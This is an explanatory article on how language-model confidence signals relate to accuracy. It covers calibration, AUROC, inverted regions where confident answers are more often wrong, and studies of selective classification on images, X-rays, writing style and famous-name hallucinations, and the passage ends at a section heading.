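# Where model confidence runs opposite to accuracy, and why it matters

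## What it means for confidence to run opposite to accuracy

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones, so people who build on these models look for another way to tell when to rely on an answer. They often use a confidence signal, which is any number read from a model and taken to show how likely its answer is to be right. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) proposes using such a number as a gate, so that a system acts on answers that score above a threshold and passes the rest to a human reviewer.

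A confidence gate only makes sense if answers with high confidence are right more often than answers with low confidence. On most collections of questions they are. On some collections, confidence has no bearing on correctness, and for a few kinds of input the model errs most often where its confidence is highest. A set of inputs like that is called an inverted region if the inputs can be identified by a feature visible before anyone grades the answers, such as a topic or a famous name in the question. Without this condition the idea would be empty, since anyone could create an inverted region after grading by combining a model's confident mistakes with a few correct answers given with low confidence.

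### Five confidence signals

Token probability comes straight out of the way a model writes. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, known as a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, asked 14 chat models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of the single token that gave the answer, such as the letter B. A longer answer has a probability for each of its many tokens, and the common way to combine them is to average their logarithms.

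Stated confidence is what the model reports when asked how confident it is, as a number or a phrase like "almost certain". It requires no access to the model's internals, so it is the easiest signal to get from a commercial system. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that stated confidence is more than token probability put into words. The study used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) researchers can read and alter. A representation of confidence formed just after the answer, before the model reported its rating. When the researchers transplanted the activations at that position from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, reported confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The activations also explained differences in stated confidence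 that token probability could not. To compute a related measure, P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of the token "True".

Agreement, also known as self-consistency, measures confidence as the share of a model's answers that match when it answers the same question several times with some randomness. If eight of ten answers name the same city, agreement is 0.8.

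Simple counting fails when answers are whole sentences, because the same fact can be worded many ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by meaning, placing two answers together when each implied the other. They computed the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p. In the version that needs only the text of the answers, p is the share of samples in a group. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two meanings gives about 0.69. Low semantic entropy therefore counts as high confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a conversion in which zero entropy gives a confidence of 1, and confidence falls smoothly towards 0 as entropy rises.

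A probe reads the model's activations instead of its output. Alves and Vermeersch took the 2,304 activations that a small model computes at the last token of its answer, standardised them, multiplied each by a weight, added the results to a constant, and mapped the total to a value between 0 and 1. They fitted the weights to answers they had already graded as right or wrong. A probe therefore needs access to the model's internals. It also needs graded examples, which the other four signals don't require.

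These signals can differ for the same answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared stated confidence with token probability in small open models on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question. Stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points higher on the same questions. A report that a model "was confident" is therefore incomplete unless it names the signal.

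### Calibration and ranking

One desirable property of a confidence signal is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right: of the answers given at 80%, 80% should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its size. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected stated confidence from 15 models on 200 unpublished questions, and five scored worse than that guesser.

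AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking, which is how well confidence places right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means ranking no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to have higher confidence.

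A model can easily be good at calibration and bad at ranking, or the reverse. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, which ranks its answers perfectly but is poorly calibrated. A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to check. Alves and Vermeersch found something close to this second case in practice. The confidence score that their model stated with its answers had an expected calibration error of only 0.07, among the lowest of the methods they compared, yet it ranked answers little better than chance and took just eight distinct values over 10,705 answers. Their probe was less well calibrated, with an error of 0.22, but ranked answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.88. Poor calibration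 is much easier to fix than poor ranking because one can rescale the scores afterward, whereas rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order doesn't change the ranking.

The other common measure of the link between confidence and correctness is a correlation coefficient. With right answers and high confidence coded as 1, and wrong answers and low confidence as 0, the ordinary correlation between correctness and confidence is called phi and runs from −1 to 1. In *How to measure metacognition*, a guide for research on people, Fleming and Lau (2014) warn that phi also shifts with a subject's general habit of giving high or low ratings. They prefer AUROC because in theory it does not. But AUROC tends to be higher on easy tasks than on hard ones, so a difference in AUROC between two tests need not mean a difference in self-assessment.

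### Overconfident, uninformative, inverted

Three hypothetical models each answer 100 questions, stating 90% confidence in 50 of their answers and 60% in the other 50. Each model gets 50 right in total.

| Confidence | Right among the 50 answers at 90% | Right among the 50 answers at 60% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 35 | 15 | 0.70 |
| Uninformative | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
| Inverted | 15 | 35 | 0.30 |

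Average confidence is 75% and accuracy 50% in every row, so all three models are overconfident by the same 25 points. A test that reported only that gap could not distinguish them, yet they call for different responses. The overconfident model's most confident answers are still its best, so a user can raise the confidence threshold or rescale the numbers. The uninformative model's confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The inverted model's confidence does, but its more confident answers are more likely to be wrong, so a person who trusts it does worse than one who ignores it.

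Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) report a case of plain overconfidence in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, in which they had chatbots guess what hand-drawn sketches depicted. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash identified 0.93 sketches out of 20 on average, but afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.40. Its few correct guesses still tended to come with higher confidence: the AUROC of its guess-by-guess confidence was 0.74, about the same as ChatGPT's 0.76. The researchers urge caution with the 0.74 because it rests on fewer than 30 correct guesses in 600.

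Whether a model's confidence is informative can depend on when the model reports it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.500 when the model rated it before solving the problem and 0.791 when it did so afterwards.

### An inverted region inside a healthy average

Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions, each with either high or low confidence. Of these answers, 900 are ordinary and 100 fall in an inverted region.

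| | High, right | High, wrong | Low, right | Low, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers (900) | 570 | 30 | 180 | 120 |
| Inverted region (100) | 20 | 60 | 12 | 8 |
| All answers (1,000) | 590 | 90 | 192 | 128 |

The AUROC for the whole set is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with each tie counted as half. The 782 right answers and 218 wrong ones make 782 × 218 = 170,476 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 590 × 128 = 75,520 of them. The two answers tie in 590 × 90 + 192 × 128 = 77,676 pairs, which count as 38,838. The AUROC is (75,520 + 38,838) ÷ 170,476, or about 0.67.

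The region alone has 32 right and 68 wrong answers, which make 2,176 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 20 × 8 = 160 pairs, and the two are tied in 20 × 60 + 12 × 8 = 1,296. Ties count half, so they add 648, and the result is 808 ÷ 2,176, or about 0.37. The phi correlation between confidence and accuracy is about +0.30 for the whole set and −0.30 for the region.

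An AUROC of 0.67 is unremarkable for a language model, and nobody would suspect a reversal from that number alone. Calibration would not reveal it either. Over all 1,000 answers, high-confidence answers are right 87% of the time and low-confidence answers 60%. If the model stated exactly those percentages, its calibration error over the whole set would be practically zero, but its "87%" answers inside the region would be right 25% of the time. The region holds a tenth of the answers and 60 of the 90 confident errors (wrong answers above the threshold). A gate set between high and low confidence would accept all 90.

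The pooled AUROC also falls slowly as the inverted region grows. If the proportions within the region stayed the same, it would need 750 answers beside the 900 ordinary ones before the pooled AUROC fell to 0.5. A figure above 0.5 therefore does little to rule out an inverted region, and how much of an inversion it reveals depends on the mix of questions in the test.

### How well confidence works on ordinary questions

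Inverted regions are not necessarily common. The broadest recent evidence on the normal case comes from *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026). In March and April 2026, Cacioli asked 33 models up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and had them give a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. Their confidence was informative on the whole but far from reliable. AUROC per model ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the subject areas, applied professional questions had the highest average over all models, at 0.750, and formal reasoning the lowest, at 0.655.

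Cacioli's results contain a real counterpart to the 1,000 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall AUROC of 0.712, but scored 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science, where its confidence was uninformative rather than inverted. Of the 198 combinations of model and subject area, six fall below 0.5, and the lowest is 0.464, well above the 0.37 of the invented region. But a subject area covers as many as 250 questions, typically with about 20 errors, so a small inverted region within one could go unnoticed.

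The choice of signal can matter as much as the choice of model. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.522, while agreement over five samples had 0.752. Farquhar and colleagues tested older models and found an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe over 30 combinations of model and task. Alves and Vermeersch got 0.80 from token probability when they averaged over the answer alone, and 0.64 when they included the surrounding formatting. Results also depend on the test and the prompt. Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence scored 0.565 in Cacioli's study, but *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.74 for the same model on trivia questions, with 0.76 for token probability.

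More capable models have tended to rank their answers better. Among the 14 chat models that Plaut and colleagues tested, AUROC rose closely with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), while calibration error showed no such link. But AUROC can rise without better self-assessment. Cacioli found that it jumped from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for its successor, Gemma 4 31B, mostly because the newer model correctly answered questions that the older one had got wrong with high confidence. On questions that only the older model got right, the newer model's average confidence was still 90.8. People can also rank their answers poorly. On the trivia questions that Cash and colleagues used, human volunteers had an AUROC of 0.50, while the four chatbots ranged from 0.48 to 0.65.

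Confidence normally has a modest positive relation to accuracy, so a claim of inversion needs good evidence. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper described DeepSeek-R1 as catastrophically inverted on a separate test in which models keep or withdraw each answer. He retracted that description after tracing it to a scoring error. The model had withdrawn 95% of its correct answers, and it made only six errors, too few to establish any relation between withdrawal and correctness. In the same revision, he corrected the AUROC of GPT-oss-120B from 0.530 to 0.800, because his software had filled in a confidence of 50 wherever it failed to find one in the output.

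There is also some doubt about what stated confidence measures when it does track accuracy. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models to judge, yes or no, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely shared one scale of difficulty and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Once the researchers removed the questions on which every model agreed, the relation between confidence and performance collapsed. Many of these judgements came before any attempt at an answer, when confidence tends to be least informative, so the result may understate what a model can report afterwards. Still, if confidence largely reflects how hard a question looks, it should track accuracy where apparent difficulty is a fair guide to real difficulty, and it is most likely to run opposite to accuracy on hard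 questions that look easy.

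## Cues that usually help and sometimes mislead: photographs, X-rays and a writer's age

Some hard questions look easy because they contain a cue that usually indicates the answer. A bird photographed over water is probably a waterbird, and a person's surname often matches their country of birth. A model that has learned such a cue does well on most inputs, but it can be confident and wrong when the cue is misleading. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that accepting only answers above a confidence threshold can lower accuracy on such inputs. On one group of photographs, accuracy among the accepted answers fell as the threshold rose.

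The researchers chose five datasets on which earlier studies had shown that models rely on a cue.

| Dataset | Question for the model | Cue | Rarest combination in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Does this person have blond hair? | Gender | Blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 |
| Waterbirds | Is this a waterbird or a landbird? | Background | Waterbirds on land: 56 of 4,795 |
| CheXpert-device | Does this X-ray show fluid around the lung? | A chest tube or other support device | Fluid without a device: 5,467 of 112,100 |
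| CivilComments | Is this online comment toxic? | A mention of Christianity | Toxic comments with a mention: 2,446 of 269,038 |
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | Words such as "never" | Sentences that follow, with such a word: 1,521 of 206,175 |

Doctors treat fluid around the lung by draining it through a tube, so a tube in a chest X-ray usually means that the patient has the condition. A model that relies on the tube will tend to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, including some whom nobody has diagnosed or treated yet.

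Jones and colleagues trained standard neural networks to minimise average error, then sorted the test inputs into groups, one for each combination of correct answer and cue. As they raised the confidence threshold, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy in the worst group (the one with the lowest accuracy) fell on CelebA. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others, with large gains only at very low coverage, where few answers remain and the estimates are noisy. On MultiNLI, confidence was informative in every group, but less so where the cue misled. As coverage dropped from all answers to half of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

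The researchers measured confidence as the softmax probability of the chosen answer. They also ran each network ten times with random parts switched off, counting a stable output as confident, and got much the same results.

They also tested whether the gate was at least neutral between groups by comparing it with a hypothetical random gate. The random gate accepts the same number of right answers and the same number of wrong answers as the real one, but they are drawn at random from all the model's right and wrong answers. The worst group did substantially worse under the real gate than under the random one, so abstaining mostly benefited groups that were already doing well.

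### Why accuracy can fall as the threshold rises

For a question with two possible answers, Jones and colleagues converted the probability p of the chosen answer into a confidence of ½ log(p ÷ (1 − p)). A probability of 50% gives a confidence of 0, 88% gives 1 and 98% gives 2. The margin of an answer is its confidence if the answer is right and the negative of its confidence if the answer is wrong, so a confident error has a large negative margin.

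A gate with threshold τ accepts right answers with margins of τ or more and wrong answers with margins of −τ or less. Everything in between goes to review. If F(x) is the share of answers with a margin of at most x, then

accuracy at threshold τ = (1 − F(τ)) ÷ (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

Jones and colleagues proved a theorem about margins whose distribution is symmetric and left-log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution function F is concave (its slope never increases) from the far left up to the mean. Normal distributions, uniform distributions and even mixtures of two normal distributions with equal spread all qualify. For such margins, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if the model gets at least half the answers right without a gate, and never improves it if the model gets fewer than half right.

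The proof compares how fast right and wrong answers drop out. Write f for the density that goes with F. As the threshold rises, wrong answers drop out at the proportional rate f(−τ) ÷ F(−τ) and right answers at the rate f(τ) ÷ (1 − F(τ)). Accuracy goes up when the wrong answers drop out faster. Because the distribution is symmetric about its mean μ, the rate for right answers equals f(2μ − τ) ÷ F(2μ − τ), which makes both rates values of the same function, f ÷ F, at two different points. Left-log-concavity means that this function never rises from left to right. When μ is negative, the point 2μ − τ lies to the left of −τ, so right answers drop out at least as fast as wrong ones and accuracy cannot rise. (Thresholds smaller than the distance from μ to zero need a short separate argument.)

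If a group's margins follow a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, 31% of its answers have margins above 0 and are right. With every answer accepted, accuracy is therefore 31%. At threshold 1, the accepted answers are the 6.7% with margins above 1, which are right, and the 30.9% with margins below −1, which are wrong. Accuracy among the accepted answers falls to 6.7 ÷ (6.7 + 30.9), or 18%, because raising the threshold removed 78% of the right answers and only 55% of the wrong ones. The last column below shows the reverse case, a group with mean +0.5.

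| Threshold | Share of answers accepted | Accuracy, mean −0.5 | Accuracy, mean +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| 1 | 38% | 18% | 82% |
| 2 | 7% | 9% | 91% |

Within the group with mean −0.5, confidence has an AUROC of about 0.34. The gate accepts the same share of both groups at every threshold, so monitoring only acceptance rates would not distinguish them. If the group with the negative mean is a small part of a population on which the model mostly succeeds, average accuracy rises with the threshold while the group's own accuracy falls.

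CelebA fits the theorem, since the model got fewer than half of the worst group right with no confidence threshold. The theorem doesn't cover Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, where the model got more than half of the worst group right. But the margins in those groups had a longer tail on the left, the side with the confident errors. As coverage shrank, accuracy in those groups first rose and then fell, so a moderate threshold helped them and a strict one hurt them. Jones and colleagues left open what produces such curves in general.

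Low accuracy alone does not mean that confidence runs opposite to accuracy, either. Gemini 1.5 Flash misidentified nearly all of Cash and colleagues' sketches, yet its few correct guesses still tended to have higher confidence. The condition on the shape of the margins also matters, and it fits a choice between two answers better than an open question, where a model can be mostly wrong and still do far better than chance.

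### Groups that only the answer key can identify

An inverted region has to be recognisable before anyone grades the answers. The group of blond men doesn't meet this requirement, because anyone can see that a photograph shows a man, but the model's task is to determine whether he is blond. Jones and colleagues define every group in their study by both the cue and the correct answer, which makes a reversal easier to produce than it may seem.

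Even a perfectly calibrated model can be more confident in its wrong answers than its right ones within a group. Suppose a model looks at photographs of 1,000 men. It gives 900 of them a 2% chance of being blond, and 18 of those are blond. It gives the other 100 a 60% chance, and 60 of those are blond. The model therefore labels the 900 "not blond" with 98% confidence and the 100 "blond" with 60% confidence. Accepting only answers with at least 90% confidence leaves the 900 and raises overall accuracy from 94% to 98%. But all 18 blond men among the 900 are mislabeled, so accuracy among blond men falls from 77% to zero. The AUROC within that group is also zero, because the model is more confident about every blond man it gets wrong than about any it gets right.

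The CelebA result shows that the errors the gate lets through fall on people who don't fit the cue, but it therefore doesn't establish that the model's confidence was a bad guide on photographs of men. Such errors seriously harm patients with undiagnosed fluid around the lung, whether or not the confidence figures are sound. A hospital couldn't respond by sending those patients to a radiologist, because finding them is the task it gave the model.

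In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) found a reversal in models that predict a number instead of a category. They predicted patients' annual medical expenses from age, body mass index and similar facts, and accepted a prediction only when its estimated variance was low. As they accepted fewer predictions, the error shrank for women and grew for men, the smaller group in the data. A patient's sex is known before the expenses are, so men form an inverted region in the strict sense, at least for that model and dataset.

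Shah and colleagues explain how this can happen with an artificial example in which no cue misleads the model about the answer. The target is the sum of two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each between 0 and 1, plus random noise. For 90% of cases the noise has variance 0.1X₁ + 0.15X₂. For the other 10% it has variance 0.1X₁ + 0.15(1 − X₂), so noise increases with X₂ in the majority but decreases with it in the minority. A model that isn't given a case's group has to use the variance of the mixture, which is 0.1X₁ + 0.12X₂ + 0.015.

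With X₁ at 0.5, the estimated variance is 0.065 when X₂ is 0 and 0.185 when X₂ is 1, but the true values for the minority are 0.20 and 0.05. The gate therefore accepts the minority cases with the noisiest outcomes and rejects those the model could have predicted best. The predictions are equally good for both groups, but for the minority the estimated variance changes with X₂ in the wrong direction. When Shah and colleagues based the estimate on X₁ alone, error fell as coverage fell in both groups, though overall error was slightly higher.

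They also proved that this kind of reversal cannot occur if the representation, the summary of the inputs from which the model computes its predictions, meets a certain condition. If, given the representation, the outcome has the same average and variance in every group, then lowering coverage reduces the error in each group.

### Later tests on birds and X-rays

Results from November 2026 come close to testing the theorem directly, although the researchers were studying why a confidence gate accepts some groups of images less often than others. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) ran three models on the Waterbirds test images without further training: OpenAI's CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION data, and Google's SigLIP. These models classify an image by comparing it with short written descriptions. One set of descriptions named 200 bird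 species, which the researchers pooled into waterbirds and landbirds. The other set used only the words "waterbird" and "landbird", and the models were much less accurate with it. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, dropped from 84.5% to 70.6%.

Confidence was how far the winning description scored above the runner-up. The table shows the worst-performing group's error rate on accepted images as the coverage target falls.

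| Model and descriptions | 90% coverage | 80% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, species | 30.6% | 28.1% | 24.0% |
| LAION CLIP, species | 30.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| SigLIP, species | 6.7% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP, two words | 57.2% | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| LAION CLIP, two words | 73.0% | 76.7% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP, two words | 51.2% | 52.3% | 52.7% |

A stricter gate reduced the worst group's error wherever that error was below one half and increased it wherever it was above. SigLIP's rise of 1.5 points is small enough to be chance, but the overall pattern is what we would expect from the theorem. Both halves of the table used the same images and models, so changing the wording alone turned a useful confidence signal into an inverted one for the birds that didn't match their backgrounds.

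The reversal also depended on the confidence signal. It went away when Sahoo and colleagues used the winning description's raw score instead of its lead over the runner-up. With the two-word descriptions, worst-group error for OpenAI's CLIP fell from 52.5% at 90% coverage to 50.4% at 70%, and for LAION's from 68.9% to 67.2%. But the raw score did worse in other tests. On Waterbirds with species descriptions, overall error at 80% coverage was 1.5 to 2.3 points higher. On NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects in settings such as grass, rock and dim light, the raw score increased error in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

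Sahoo and colleagues also tested whether the background itself affects confidence. They pasted birds onto new backgrounds to make 23,176 images, then compared the effect of switching between land and water with that of switching to another background of the same type. With species descriptions, switching between land and water changed the lead 1.67 times as much as switching within a type for OpenAI's CLIP, 1.56 times as much for LAION's and 1.39 times as much for SigLIP. Pasted images may contain artefacts that natural photographs lack, but the experiment gives more direct evidence than a correlation would that the background affects confidence as well as the answer.

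On average, the model was less confident about the mismatched birds than about the others. With species descriptions and 80% coverage, the gate's acceptance rate was 13 to 22 percentage points lower for the least-covered group than for the whole test set. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models are usually less certain about under-represented groups, so a system that abstains when uncertain serves those groups less often. Confident error is a separate problem, but it can affect the same group. A gate may send many of the mismatched birds to review while the model is still wrong about most of those the gate accepts.

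For X-rays, the evidence of a shortcut is much stronger than the evidence of inversion. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examined a model for detecting collapsed lungs, which doctors treat with a chest drain. Most of the X-rays with that diagnosis in the dataset showed a drain, so those patients were already being treated. The model's AUROC was 0.940 for collapsed lungs with drains and 0.770 for those without. These figures measure how well the model tells sick patients from healthy ones, but they don't show whether its confident answers were right.

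In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activations of MedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP. The classifiers were overconfident about collapsed lungs, whether or not the image showed a drain. Among X-rays of patients without a collapsed lung, average confidence was higher when a drain was present. But the researchers measured confidence as distance from 50%, so the higher average could reflect more confidence in correct answers as easily as more confidence in wrong ones. The drain labels are also doubtful, since three of the five images the researchers inspected by eye showed a drain despite being labelled as having none.

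Jones and colleagues did apply a gate to CheXpert-device, with mixed results. They had deliberately strengthened the cue by selecting training images so that device and diagnosis matched in 90% of them. Waterbirds is also artificial, made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. The clearest reversal in their study came from CelebA, where the link between gender and hair colour was already in the photographs.

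### Training for the worst group

Given the theorem, one possible repair is to raise each group's accuracy well above one half before withholding any low-confidence predictions, because confidence is then more likely to track accuracy within the group. Jones and colleagues retrained their models with group distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, whereas this method minimises the average loss of the group where it is highest, so the model can't make up for failure on blond men by doing slightly better on everyone else.

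The retrained models' accuracy varied much less across groups, and their worst-group accuracy consistently rose as coverage fell. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst group still gained a little less than it would have under the random gate. The method doesn't target confidence directly, but once the model stopped failing on the worst group, that group's margins came to resemble those of the whole dataset.

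The few exceptions include two MultiNLI groups in which accuracy dropped when the gate accepted only the most confident answers. Jones and colleagues read the 20 examples with the highest confidence in those groups and found that 17 were mislabeled in the dataset. Some apparent confident errors are therefore labeling mistakes, and they make up more of the remaining errors as the confidence threshold rises, because a good model's real errors drop out first.

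The method requires someone to label every training example with its group, which is expensive and possible only if the developers know what the misleading cue is. Researchers have since looked for ways around this, but *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still classifies the methods it compares by whether they use group labels from the training data, the validation data or both.

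One approach uses the model's own uncertainty to find rare examples, then gives them more weight in training. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) tried this on images of digits whose colour matched their class in 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Accuracy on a mismatched group rose from 3.74% to 84.58%. The approach can only work if the model is measurably uncertain about the rare examples, and the confident errors on CelebA show that softmax probability does not always reveal such uncertainty.

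### Guessing a writer's age

The models in these studies are classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, looked for a similar effect in general-purpose language models, with writing style as the cue and the model's stated confidence as the signal.

Lee used three handwritten answers to an extra-credit question about happiness on a community-college biology exam. The writers were a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. Lee chose this set because it defies expectations. The 17-year-old wrote in a formal, hedged and abstract style, while the 45-year-old wrote casually and with some humour. Each model saw all three texts together and had to match them one-to-one with the three combinations of age and gender, giving a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. In July 2026, Lee ran 1,081 sessions over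 six versions of the task, testing five models that were recent at the time and GPT-4o, from 2024.

The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the version in which the prompt said nothing about where the texts came from. Random matching would get a third of the texts right. The correlations between confidence and correctness pool that version with three others, in which the prompt mentioned a college biology final, called the texts a written survey, or said that people adapt their style to their audience.

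| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Sessions with the 17-year-old's text right | Correlation, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 33 of 36 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 12 of 17 | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 20 of 40 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 8 of 42 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 8 of 42 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 4 of 42 | +0.02 |

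Grok, GPT-4o and DeepSeek did about as well as guessing, and they usually attributed the teenager's text to the 28-year-old woman. DeepSeek was heavily overconfident, but its confidence was uninformative rather than inverted, and it varied so little that it could hardly have tracked accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within a point of its accuracy, but its confidence on individual matches didn't indicate which were right either. Claude Fable 5 was the only model with a significant positive correlation between confidence and accuracy, and it was underconfident by 27 points.

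Lee reports that confidence was significantly higher on wrong matches for Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, and adds that a confidence gate would send the wrong set of answers to review. That conclusion is less certain than the table suggests.

The matches within a session are not independent. When a model matches three texts one-to-one, getting one wrong means getting at least one other wrong, so a session can have zero, one or three right answers. Lee's tests of accuracy against chance allow for this, but the correlations treat every match as a separate observation, even though GPT-4o's 396 matches come from only 132 sessions. Counting each session as a single observation is about the harshest correction possible, and under it the correlations for Grok and GPT-4o remain statistically significant while those for Gemini and Claude do not.

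A more serious objection is that there are only three texts. Suppose a model reports slightly higher confidence for one text than for the others, whatever answer it gives, and that text is the hardest. The pooled correlation will be negative even if confidence has no relation to correctness for any single text. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which relationships within subgroups can disappear or reverse in the combined data (*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*).

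Lee's counts show that differences between texts could account for most or all of the negative correlation. When Grok knew nothing about the source of the texts, it matched the 17-year-old's text correctly in 8 of 42 attempts and the two adults' texts in 36 of 84. If it had stated one fixed confidence for the teenager's text and a slightly lower one for the other two, the correlation would have been −0.24, a little stronger than the −0.21 that Lee reports. For GPT-4o, the same assumption gives −0.10, compared with a reported −0.27. But the counts are also consistent with one adult's text being much easier than the other, and if GPT-4o's confidence was lowest for that text, the correlation could be as strong as −0.25. Real confidence ratings vary from session to session, which would weaken the effect, so these calculated figures are limits on its size, not estimates.

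Pooling the four versions of the task could also have affected the correlations, because the wording of the prompt changed accuracy. Mentioning a biology final lowered Claude's accuracy from 94% to 69%, and calling the texts a survey raised GPT-4o's from 25% to 46%. If a model's confidence also shifted between versions, the pooled correlation would partly reflect those differences between versions. This applies to Claude's positive correlation as much as to the negative ones.

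Even a correlation that survived all this would not establish an inverted region. Lee selected a formal text whose author turned out to be young, and that selection depends on the answer, as picking out the blond men does. Formal, hedged prose in general could define a region, because a reader can recognise it without knowing who wrote it. But in ordinary collections of writing, formal prose may well come mostly from older people, and a model that relied on style would then be right about most of it. There is also no comparison with human readers, who might make the same mistake with the same confidence.

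Lee describes the work as a case study of a mechanism and does not claim to estimate how common the error is. The study shows that several models repeatedly made a specific mistake about one text while stating high confidence. Lee has published the raw outputs, so anyone can compute the correlation separately for each text and prompt version. Testing whether confidence runs opposite to accuracy on formal writing in general would require many formal texts by writers of all ages, chosen without regard to whether the style fits the writer's age.

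## Familiar names with wrong facts attached

A famous name can mislead a language model much as a watery background misleads a bird classifier. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu but built his career in Chicago, and text about him often mentions Chicago. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" has followed a strong link that helps it with many other questions. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use this example to argue that a model's internal signals mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it learned about a name, and are a poor guide to whether the recalled answer is true. (Their example of a correct answer from the same link is that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught law there and studied elsewhere, so the mistake is an easy one for people too.)

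### How a model recalls a fact about a name

Language models process text in a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's representation, which is a list of numbers. Earlier research on correct answers found that models recall facts in three steps. In the early layers, information from training collects in the representation of the name. For Obama, this might include politics, Hawaii, Chicago and his family. The middle layers then carry some of this information to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the next word. They do this through attention, an operation that lets one token's representation take in information from others. The upper layers then pick out the requested attribute and give it a high probability.

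These steps can all work normally and still produce "Chicago". The name's representation fills with information, attention carries it forward, and the upper layers select a city strongly linked to Obama. No step checks the result against a record of where he was born. When the model has little information about a name, such as "Brenda Johnston", there is little to carry forward, so it falls back on a plausible city such as Portland and spreads its probability over many alternatives.

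A hallucination is a fluent but false statement by a model. Cheang and colleagues call errors like "Chicago" associated hallucinations and errors like "Portland" unassociated hallucinations. If they are right that associated hallucinations come from the same process as correct answers, it should be hard to distinguish them from correct answers using signals that measure that process.

### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the name

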